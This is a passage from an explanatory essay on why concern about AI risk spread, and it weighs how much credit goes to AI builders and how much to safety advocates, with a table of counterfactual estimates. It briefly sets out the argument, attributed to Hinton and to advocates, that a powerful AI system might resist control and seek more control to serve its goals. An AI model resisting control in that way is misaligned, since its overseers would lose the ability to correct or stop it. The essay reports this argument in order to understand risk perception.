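Selman thought that researchers changed their minds because AI began to work. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* similarly predicts that beliefs about AI risk will converge as the risks become more apparent. Recent events fit this view. In September 2026 mathematicians expressed "extreme concern" about the pace of AI and urged the Royal Society to declare an emergency, according to Times Higher Education's *Royal Society urged to declare AI ‘emergency’* (2026). By then AI was solving problems they had worked on for years. Hinton and Bengio changed their minds after seeing what the latest language models could do.

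Progress in AI alone doesn't explain who became worried. LeCun shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, understood the technology as well as they did and saw the same models, but he was not persuaded. Progress also doesn't explain why support for safety research rose most while forecasts weren't changing. A capable chatbot shows people that AI is powerful, but they still need an argument to conclude that a more powerful system might resist control. When Hinton explained his fears in 2023, he said that an AI system would probably seek more control because control helps with almost any goal. Advocates had been making that argument for more than a decade.

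The builders were also partly responsible for progress in AI. If OpenAI brought capable chatbots forward by one to three years, it also brought forward the concern they caused. But people gain little from recognizing a danger earlier if they do so only because the danger itself came earlier. The advocates, by contrast, gave people reasons to prepare before the technology was dangerous.

The table gives a judgement for each audience. The last two columns are estimates of what would probably have happened, and nobody can test them.

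| Audience | Who moved first | Without the builders | Without the advocates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | Advocates, especially Russell | Fewer experiments and jobs in alignment, and a later surge of interest | Concern mostly about ordinary failures, with little attention to loss of control until AI was much stronger |
| Companies | DeepMind's founders | Safety policies later and under pressure, as at Meta | Similar laboratories, with weaker demands for oversight and fewer safety staff |
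| The public | Neither, since films came first | Less attention until someone else released a capable chatbot | Similar levels of worry, but vaguer reasons for it |
| Governments | Advocates, by a few weeks in 2023 | Public testing institutes with less access to models | Slower and narrower action, mostly on jobs and misinformation |

### Three views of who deserves the credit

Amodei holds the view most favourable to the builders. He thinks a company at the frontier can change what its competitors do, and Open Philanthropy gave a similar reason for funding OpenAI in 2017. The comparison with Meta and the access to models that Britain obtained both support this view. Altman's argument is broader. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI argued that releasing AI gradually gives people and governments time to understand it and adapt. ChatGPT did get far more people to think about AI than any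 book had. But his argument is convincing only if recognition of the danger grows faster than the danger itself. By late 2026 the builders themselves were saying that AI was moving too quickly for governments to keep up.

In *The end is nigh*, an article for The Spectator, Alton gives much more credit to an advocate, Yudkowsky, whom he describes as one of the first people to take superintelligent AI seriously. He traces Yudkowsky's influence on DeepMind, OpenAI and the effective altruism movement. The argument for the advocates is that the builders' concern came largely from them, but people who had listened to their warnings also founded the laboratories that the advocates now want to stop. In *The toxoplasma of AGI doom and capabilities*, a discussion on LessWrong, one participant defends the advocates by arguing that market forces would eventually have produced AGI anyway, so the choice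 was whether it came with a warning. This defence is fair if AGI would have arrived only slightly later without the new laboratories, but weaker if safety researchers needed the lost years.

Some people think neither group deserves much credit for the change among researchers. Selman attributes it to the technology itself. O'Donovan and colleagues question how widely researchers recognize the risk in the first place. They think a few powerful voices dominate the public debate, and point out that the media and policymakers give existential risk a prominence that few researchers do. In their view, researchers treat AI as a "normal" technology whose main dangers come from how people use it. Their survey is good evidence of what researchers thought in mid-2024, but AI has advanced a great deal since, and Sandle's more recent figures suggest that a majority of researchers may now want to slow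 its development.
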